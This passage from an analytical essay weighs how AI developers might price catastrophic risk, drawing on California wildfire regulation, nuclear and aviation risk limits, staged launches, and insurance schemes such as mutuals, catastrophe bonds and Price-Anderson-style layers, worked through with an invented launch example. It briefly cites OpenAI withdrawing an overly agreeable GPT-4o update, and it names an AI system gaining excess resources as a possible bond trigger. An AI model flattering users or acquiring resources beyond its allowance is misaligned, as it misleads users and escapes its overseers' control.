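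Mussey Grade Road Alliance also points to a conflict of interest. Utilities earn a return on the money they invest (for PG&E, about 10% on shareholders' equity in 2025), so a method that favors burying lines also favors higher profits. The CPUC now requires any utility that uses a power law and gives large losses extra weight to also show its results without that weight.

An AI developer would have the opposite incentive from a utility, whose customers pay for its safety measures. The developer pays for its own and earns money by launching. With PG&E's multiplier, the expected harm from the launch would rise from $50 million to about $375 million a year, making the launch a bad investment. No regulator approves the developer's budget, and if it were free to choose its multiplier, it would be tempted to choose a low one.

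### What the wildfire rules have changed

The rules have made utilities' assumptions public, so a community group can critique PG&E's multiplier in a legal brief. The rules also increasingly affect which projects can go ahead. Draft rules for a ten-year program to bury power lines admitted only projects with a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1, according to Energy Central. In CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), the regulator asks whether the same minimum should apply to utilities' other safety investments, and whether measures required by law should be exempt.

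It is less clear that the rules have kept spending under control. Wildfire prevention took up 27% of the revenue PG&E needed from customers in 2024, and 17% at the two other large electric utilities. It costs a typical household about $250 to $490 a year. These figures explain why the CPUC now worries about affordability as well as fire, but they don't show whether the money was well spent.

The CPUC has also not decided how much risk is acceptable. It admits that the answer is currently implied by whatever measures the utilities propose. In 2025 it postponed setting a standard, and it now aims for a proposed decision in late 2027. The consumer group TURN is "highly skeptical" that the effort will succeed unless the standard reflects what vulnerable customers can afford. Commissioner Darcie Houck has warned against "risk reduction at any cost", according to Energy Central's *New rulemakings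 at the CPUC*.

### Borrowing a limit from nuclear power or aviation

A developer could avoid choosing a limit by copying one from an older industry. California's utilities reviewed the options in SCE, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E's *Joint Survey Report Regarding Risk Tolerance Approaches* (2026). They found that regulators often set some baseline, but numerical ones are less common than one might expect. American airline rules, for example, require a safety management system but set no fixed level of risk. The utilities conclude that the industries most like theirs are strongly averse to catastrophe, a conclusion that also supports their own multipliers.

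The American nuclear regulator set a goal in 1986 that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's risk of dying in an accident, and another that it should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. If people have a 1 in 2,000 chance of accidental death each year, the first goal allows a reactor to add up to 1 in 2 million.

Suppose the $50 billion of harm from the launch consisted of 5,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each and spread evenly over a country of 340 million people. Each person's yearly risk from the launch would be 0.001 × 5,000 / 340 million, or about 1 in 68 million. The launch would easily meet the nuclear goal, and would still meet it if the disaster happened once every 30 years, because the goal limits each person's risk and the deaths are spread over so many people.

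Some regulators therefore set stricter limits on the probability of accidents that would kill more people. A strict rule might allow an accident that kills 10 people to happen once in 100,000 years, and make the limit a hundred times stricter for every tenfold increase in deaths. Extended to 5,000 deaths, the rule would allow one disaster in 25 billion years. The two borrowed limits differ by a factor of almost a billion, so the choice between them affects the decision far more than any later argument about the numbers.

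CPUC staff proposed a limit based on the cost of a disaster. In its simplest form, the limit would make a 1% chance of losing $1 billion and a 0.01% chance of losing $100 billion equally acceptable. PG&E objected that this would allow events with enormous losses, and TURN objected that utilities could manipulate such a complex method.

An AI developer should set one limit on catastrophic risk for all its products over a whole year, because small risks add up across conversations and models. Designers of large airliners have to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, usually taken to mean no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. If a developer applied the same figure to each conversation and had a billion conversations a year, it would be accepting an average of one disaster a year. The California Public Utilities Commission took a step toward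 limiting total risk in 2025, when it told utilities to report the total risk that remains after all their safety measures.

The developer still has to show that it meets the limit, whatever the limit is. Nuclear engineers can combine failure rates for pumps and valves that have run for decades, but nobody has comparable rates for the ways a new model might cause a disaster.

### Choosing an option that is rarely terrible

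A committee that can't choose between probabilities can compare its options under several of them. Economists call an option robust if it gives acceptable results under every plausible probability. Suppose the developer could also sell the model only to customers it has vetted, which would earn $30 million a year and carry one-twentieth of the chance of disaster. The table shows the yearly gain, in millions of dollars, after subtracting all the expected harm. The columns give the yearly chance of disaster from a full launch without the safeguard.

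| Option | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to everyone | 95 | 50 | −400 |
| Launch with the $5 million safeguard | 92.5 | 70 | −155 |
| Sell only to vetted customers | 29.8 | 27.5 | 5 |
| Do not launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selling to vetted customers is the only option that makes money in every column. It also does best on another common test, which measures how far each option can fall short of the best one in the same column. Vetted sales fall short by at most about $65 million, compared with up to $405 million for a full launch and $95 million for doing nothing.

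The developer must decide which columns to include, even though it doesn't have to say which is most likely. The second test favors launching with the safeguard if a manager leaves out the 1% column as alarmist, but favors not launching if someone adds a 10% column. The committee should set the range of probabilities before it sees the results, ideally with help from people who have no stake in the launch. It should also ask for more options, since the best answer in this example was neither launching as planned nor giving up.

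### Launching in steps

Selling to vetted customers first also lets the developer learn about the risk before it decides on a full launch. Suppose it thinks yearly chances of 0.01% and 1% are equally likely. On the figures above, it should expand to a full launch with the safeguard only once it is about 72% sure that the lower chance is right.

A few years without a catastrophe would provide almost none of that confidence, so the developer would have to learn from more frequent events, such as attempts to misuse the model, failures of its monitors and near misses. It should decide beforehand which of these would count against expanding.

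Starting small makes most sense when one mistake is easier to correct than the other. Mussey Grade Road Alliance argues that if the CPUC wrongly approves a project to bury power lines, customers can't get the money back, but if it wrongly rejects one, it can approve it later. But before a vote in December 2025, CPUC commissioner John Reynolds said that delay "just shifts the risk forward", according to Energy Central. Both points are fair, because the damage from a fire that starts while the regulator waits can't be undone either.

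An AI developer can usually correct too much caution more easily than too little. If it limits a release, it can open the model to more customers later. It can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with its overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has published. Withdrawing a model also doesn't eliminate a weapon that someone has already built, and a staged launch doesn't prevent harm during testing.

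Steps also become harder to reverse as a product succeeds. Once the developer has thousands of customers, stopping may cost more than the first committee expected, and a manager can cite the money already spent as a reason to continue. The developer could reserve the right to withdraw the model in its customer contracts, and give the decision to expand to someone whose bonus does not depend on expansion.

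## Could shared insurance, catastrophe bonds or a government guarantee supply a price?

A developer that sets its own charge or limit for a risk can also change it when a profitable launch comes up. An outside institution could charge the developer instead. The finance department would then have to account for the risk, even if nobody there agreed with the estimate behind the charge.

A scheme improves investment decisions only if it charges the developer less for making its model safer. In the invented launch, a safeguard that halves the chance of disaster is worth $25 million a year to society as a whole. A developer with $10 billion to lose gains only $5 million of that, because it could not pay for harm beyond what it has to lose. A good price would add the other $20 million to the developer's gain. A scheme that only collects money for victims may still be worth having, but it gives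 the developer no new reason to buy the safeguard.

Most of the schemes proposed for frontier AI are adapted from those used for nuclear power, natural disasters and terrorism. Trout and colleagues surveyed several of these schemes in July 2026, in what they called a preliminary discussion, and described none that is already in use for AI catastrophes.

### A mutual owned by rivals

Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers insure each other against catastrophes by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Their model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which belongs to the owners of American nuclear plants. NEIL mainly pays for damage to its members' own plants and for the electricity they can't produce. Claims from the public go to American Nuclear Insurers, so an AI mutual that covered harm to the public would do a different job from NEIL's.

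Suppose five developers each have a launch as dangerous as the one in the example, and their mutual insurer covers $10 billion of harm from any disaster. Expected claims are 5 × 0.001 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year. If the members split this equally, each pays $10 million. If one member halves its risk, expected claims fall by $5 million, but that member saves only $1 million and its four rivals save the rest. If the mutual inspects its members and charges each for its own risk, the safer member saves the full $5 million.

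Equal premiums give members a reason to watch each other. Trout and colleagues say mutual insurers use peer pressure, spread good practices and pay for safety research that no single company would fund, since its competitors could copy the results. Nuclear companies lend engineers to their industry's safety programs, and Trout thinks AI developers could do the same for a mutual.

When the nuclear companies set up these arrangements, most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by showing each other their safety problems. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from a rival could learn how a model works and what its developer plans to release next. Several developers may also each think they are the safest and so expect to subsidize the others.

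The mutual would need its $10 billion before a disaster. If each member deposited $2 billion and wanted a 10% return on it, membership would cost $200 million a year, about twice what the launch earns, before subtracting any interest on the deposit. It would be much cheaper for members to promise to pay after a disaster, but the AI disaster that triggered the payments might also ruin several members at once.

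Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that competition law is a smaller obstacle. A federal law already shields insurers from much antitrust enforcement, but not from charges of boycott, so the mutual would need clear grounds for turning away a reckless developer. With only five members, it might also hesitate to do so, because each departure would take a fifth of its money.

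### Bonds that pay after an AI disaster

In January 2026, Daniel Reti and the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed catastrophe bonds for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers). Reti has a commercial interest in the subject as chief executive of Exona Lab, a start-up that quantifies AI risk (AI Frontiers, *Daniel Reti*).

The bonds would work like hurricane bonds, with the developer paying investors a yearly coupon for cover. Because investors put up the money in advance, victims could get compensation even if the developer went bankrupt.

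Reti and Weil add a coupon surcharge that hurricane bonds don't need. Its size would depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, much as a company with a poor credit rating pays more to borrow. Developers would have to accept outside audits and publish the results.

The hardest part of the contract is the trigger, the event that makes investors lose their money. Reti and Weil compare three kinds:

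| Trigger | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Accurate | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Fast | The event may not match the harm |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | No dispute over which company is to blame | A careless developer shares the cost with careful ones |

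They suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable event puts the money in escrow and a court's decision releases it. The trigger also affects what the price means, because a developer could get a cheap bond by choosing an event so narrowly defined that it would almost never happen, and investors would have no reason to object.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that amount, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. They think five developers might each pay $10 million a year. At those rates, the combined $50 million would buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover for the whole industry. They hope cover will reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion is a tenth of the harm from the disaster in the example.

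They see the bonds as a way to find out what investors think of the risk. If a bond failed to sell at a plausible price, they argue, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Trout and colleagues doubt that the price would be very informative, because developers know far more than investors and someone would still have to do the costly work of assessing the risk. They note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

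The doubters have the better argument, at least for the first bonds. Hurricane investors start from a modeling firm's estimate, and no comparable model exists for AI. If a bond didn't sell, it might be only because investors didn't understand the trigger, or didn't want to lose money on the bond and their technology shares in the same week. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but that costs money. Even a successful sale would leave the odds unclear. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 1.7% if investors want seven times the expected loss, but 5.2% if they want 2.3 times, the average for new bonds in spring 2026.

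Differences between the coupons on developers' bonds could be more informative. If two developers' bonds had the same trigger, but only one developer had to pay a higher coupon after releasing a new model, general caution about AI would not explain the gap.

### The layers behind American reactors

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines private insurance, a shared industry fund and a possible rescue by Congress. Nuclear plant owners buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the current amounts for the shared fund.

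| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Third | Possibly taxpayers, if Congress approves | Not fixed |

The first two layers come to $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge on the second could raise the total to about $16.3 billion, where the industry's liability ends. For the third layer, the NRC says only that Congress must determine whether more disaster relief is needed, although people often describe this layer as a government guarantee. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* adds that the law doesn't specify where the money would come from.

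An owner's premium for the first layer depends partly on inspections of its own plant, but what it can expect to pay for the second layer hardly depends on its own conduct. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that uses up the whole second layer. The owner of one reactor should then expect to pay about $1.5 million a year. Making its own reactor perfectly safe would save it only $15,800 of that, because nearly all the expected cost comes from the other 94 reactors. The second layer therefore gives each owner a much stronger financial reason to worry about the other reactors' safety than about its own, which may help explain why the industry polices itself.

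The same arrangement would work worse with AI developers. If Congress copied the amounts for five of them, each would owe up to $3 billion toward the second layer. After the $50 billion disaster, victims would have $15.5 billion, more than the $10 billion the developer could pay alone, and would have to ask Congress for the remaining $34.5 billion. But because its liability would be capped, the developer would lose only its $3 billion share, and its insurer would cover the rest of its liability. Halving the chance of disaster would save the developer about $1.75 million a year, including the reduction in a fair insurance premium, compared with $5 million without the scheme.

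For a developer rich enough to pay the full $50 billion, the saving would fall from $25 million to $1.75 million. A liability cap would therefore remove most of the financial pressure on the developers that currently have the most to lose.

Trout and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this problem. The responsible developer would first pay everything it could, and the rest of the industry would cover what remained. The developer would still risk losing all its money, and its competitors would have a reason to monitor it.

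### How large is the nuclear subsidy?

If a reactor accident did more than $16.3 billion of harm, the industry would not have to pay the excess. That protection is a subsidy, and economists have tried to estimate its average yearly value.

In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used the premiums that insurers charged for limited cover to estimate the cost of covering a worst-case accident. They got about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 rules, and $60 million under the earlier, lower cap. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the method in 1998, which reduced the $22 million to about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000.

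The table shows what these figures would imply if accidents above the cap left an average of $100 billion unpaid, an amount assumed for comparison. The estimates are in different years' dollars.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Implied yearly chance of such an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $22 million | 1 in 4,500 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $2.3 million | 1 in 43,000 |
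| Congressional Budget Office | $600,000 | 1 in 170,000 |

For 95 reactors, the first estimate implies one such accident about every 50 years and the last implies one about every 1,800 years. The estimates differ so much because the subsidy depends entirely on accidents larger than the cap, for which there is the least evidence. Premiums for the first few hundred million dollars of damage are weak evidence of how often damage reaches $100 billion, so a small change in how an economist extrapolates from them can change the estimate tenfold.

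A government charging AI developers for a guarantee would have the same problem, with even less evidence. Trout mentions that prediction markets might be used to set the fee, but thinks they need considerable work.

Trout and colleagues point out that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest profit. That profit, like the past profits of cyber insurers, is weak evidence that the price was high enough.

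### The terrorism backstop

After the September 11 attacks, Congress set up the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program to bring insurers back into the market. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. If an attack causes large enough losses, each insurer first pays its losses up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the covered lines, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. The program covers losses only up to $100 billion a year.

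An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $2 billion of terrorism claims would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $1.8 billion, or $560 million in all. The government would pay the other $1.44 billion. It charges insurers nothing in advance, but it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on business policies in general.

This gets money to victims and keeps cover available, but a building's owner pays no more for the government's share if the building is an easy target. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. They suggest that the government could require security measures, disclosure and premiums from AI developers in return for a guarantee. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private tester could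 produce.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare, in stages, a layered backstop for AI modeled on Price-Anderson. It mainly wants to keep AI adoption going, and it contrasts the United States with China, which announced measures in 2026 to make AI insurance for businesses cheaper and easier to get. Cheap insurance would help a business adopt AI, but it could also keep the risk out of that business's budget.

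### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

If developers won't buy catastrophe insurance voluntarily, the government could require it. Trout argues that whether this helped would depend on the details. A law that made many companies buy about $100 million of general AI cover would mostly apply to chatbot errors and other ordinary losses. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

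Trout proposes a narrower and more demanding law. It would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks, with at least about $2 billion of cover each. Insurers could not exclude weapons of mass destruction, critical infrastructure failures or disasters caused by large numbers of AI agents, and they would need a high financial-strength rating. Captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, would not count because they provide no outside check on a company's view of its own risk.

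Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't supply this much cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout expects the market to fail somewhere past $500 million. Trout therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual and, if they don't, having the government make insurers share the risk through a joint pool. Trout expects the pool to charge more than the mutual, which would give developers a reason to form one.

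At 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Expected claims for the launch in the example would be only $2 million a year, so nearly all of the premium would pay for capital and uncertainty. The developer would have to cancel the launch, even though it is worth $50 million a year after subtracting all the harm. Anthropic could easily afford even $200 million, which is about 0.3% of its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate.

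Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance alone would not make companies bear the costs they cause. If a developer owes victims nothing, its liability insurer owes them nothing either and has no reason to charge for the danger. California's SB 53 does little to change this. Its penalties are capped at $1 million, even for incidents that meet its threshold for a catastrophe, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

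### Would insurers make developers safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that these arrangements would supply a price, because of what happened in cyber insurance. Companies hid many attacks, so insurers had little data and did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims. Insurers mostly judged a customer's security by questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they set premiums largely by the customer's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security often got no discount.

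Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked best, partly because the lawyers they sent to manage an incident sometimes kept the findings out of the record so that nobody could use them in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, helping customers avoid liability without preventing much harm. They would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and safeguards.

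Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and refuse cover to companies without basic protections, such as a second login step. Trout adds that even crude premiums rise with the size of a business, so they can discourage a developer from expanding too fast.

That argument is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary losses, because the danger of a model that can help build a weapon depends little on how many customers it has. If premiums are based on revenue, a developer that halves the danger gets no discount, and one that uses a dangerous model only for its own research may pay very little.

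The historical evidence is mixed, but it supports Trout where losses are large. In studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, companies that bought cover for small, frequent spills sometimes became more careless. For catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, insurance seems to have reduced the harm. Insurers make more effort to prevent harm when one customer could cause them a very large loss. Trout also cites workers' compensation in the United States, where injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers liable. But insurers could learn from thousands of factory injuries a year, and they have no similar record of AI catastrophes.

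A specialist insurer with a monopoly, such as a mutual, can gain more from safety research because no competitor can copy the research and take the insurer's customers. Trout warns that such an insurer could also have a reason to keep standards low. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so the insurer may owe less if every developer is equally careless. Strict liability would remove that incentive, because the insurer would have to pay for an accident however careful the industry was.

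Some advocates of insurance would benefit from a larger market. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, calls market solutions essential to steering AI. Trout works for the insurance company AIUC, which Dattani and Kvist co-founded. Dattani also sits on the board of METR, which evaluates developers' models. AIUC could gain if regulators came to see insurance as the normal way to manage AI risk, even if a compulsory mutual never bought anything from the company.

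### What each scheme would pay for safety

The next table applies the schemes to the launch. The middle column shows what the developer would save each year by halving the chance of disaster, including the $5 million reduction in its own expected loss where its liability has no cap. The safeguard is worth $25 million a year to everyone combined, so a scheme should bring the developer's saving close to that figure. The last column ignores the cost of joining the schemes.

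| Scheme | Developer's saving | Money for victims of the $50 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $10 billion |
| Mutual with $10 billion of cover, equal premiums | $6 million | $20 billion |
| The same mutual, premiums based on each member's risk | $10 million | $20 billion |
| $100 million bond with a safety surcharge | Up to $9 million | $10.1 billion |
| Reactor-style layers and capped liability | $1.75 million | $15.5 billion, plus anything Congress approves |
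| Free government guarantee, no cap on liability | $5 million | $50 billion |
| Compulsory $2 billion policy, premium based on revenue | $5 million | $12 billion |
| The same policy, with a $20 million discount for the safeguard | $25 million | $12 billion |

(The bond's figure assumes that the best safety rating lowers the coupon from 14% to 10%.)

The government guarantee helps victims the most but gives the developer no additional reason to be careful. If the mutual can measure its members' risk, it helps victims and also gives members more reason to be careful. But because it covers only a fifth of the harm, its effect on safety is still well short of what is needed.

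An insurer could offer the discount in the last row without knowing the chance of disaster. If the compulsory policy costs $160 million a year (8% of its limit), a 12.5% discount is enough to make the safeguard worth as much to the developer as to everyone else. The insurer would only need a schedule of discounts and a way to check that the safeguard worked.

But an insurer would have little reason to offer that discount. Halving the chance of disaster would reduce its expected claims on a $2 billion policy by only $1 million a year, while the discount would reduce its premium income by $20 million. It might instead refuse to cover any developer without the safeguard, which would be a safety rule enforced by an insurer. Legislators would have to require the discount, and they would then be choosing the price of safety themselves.
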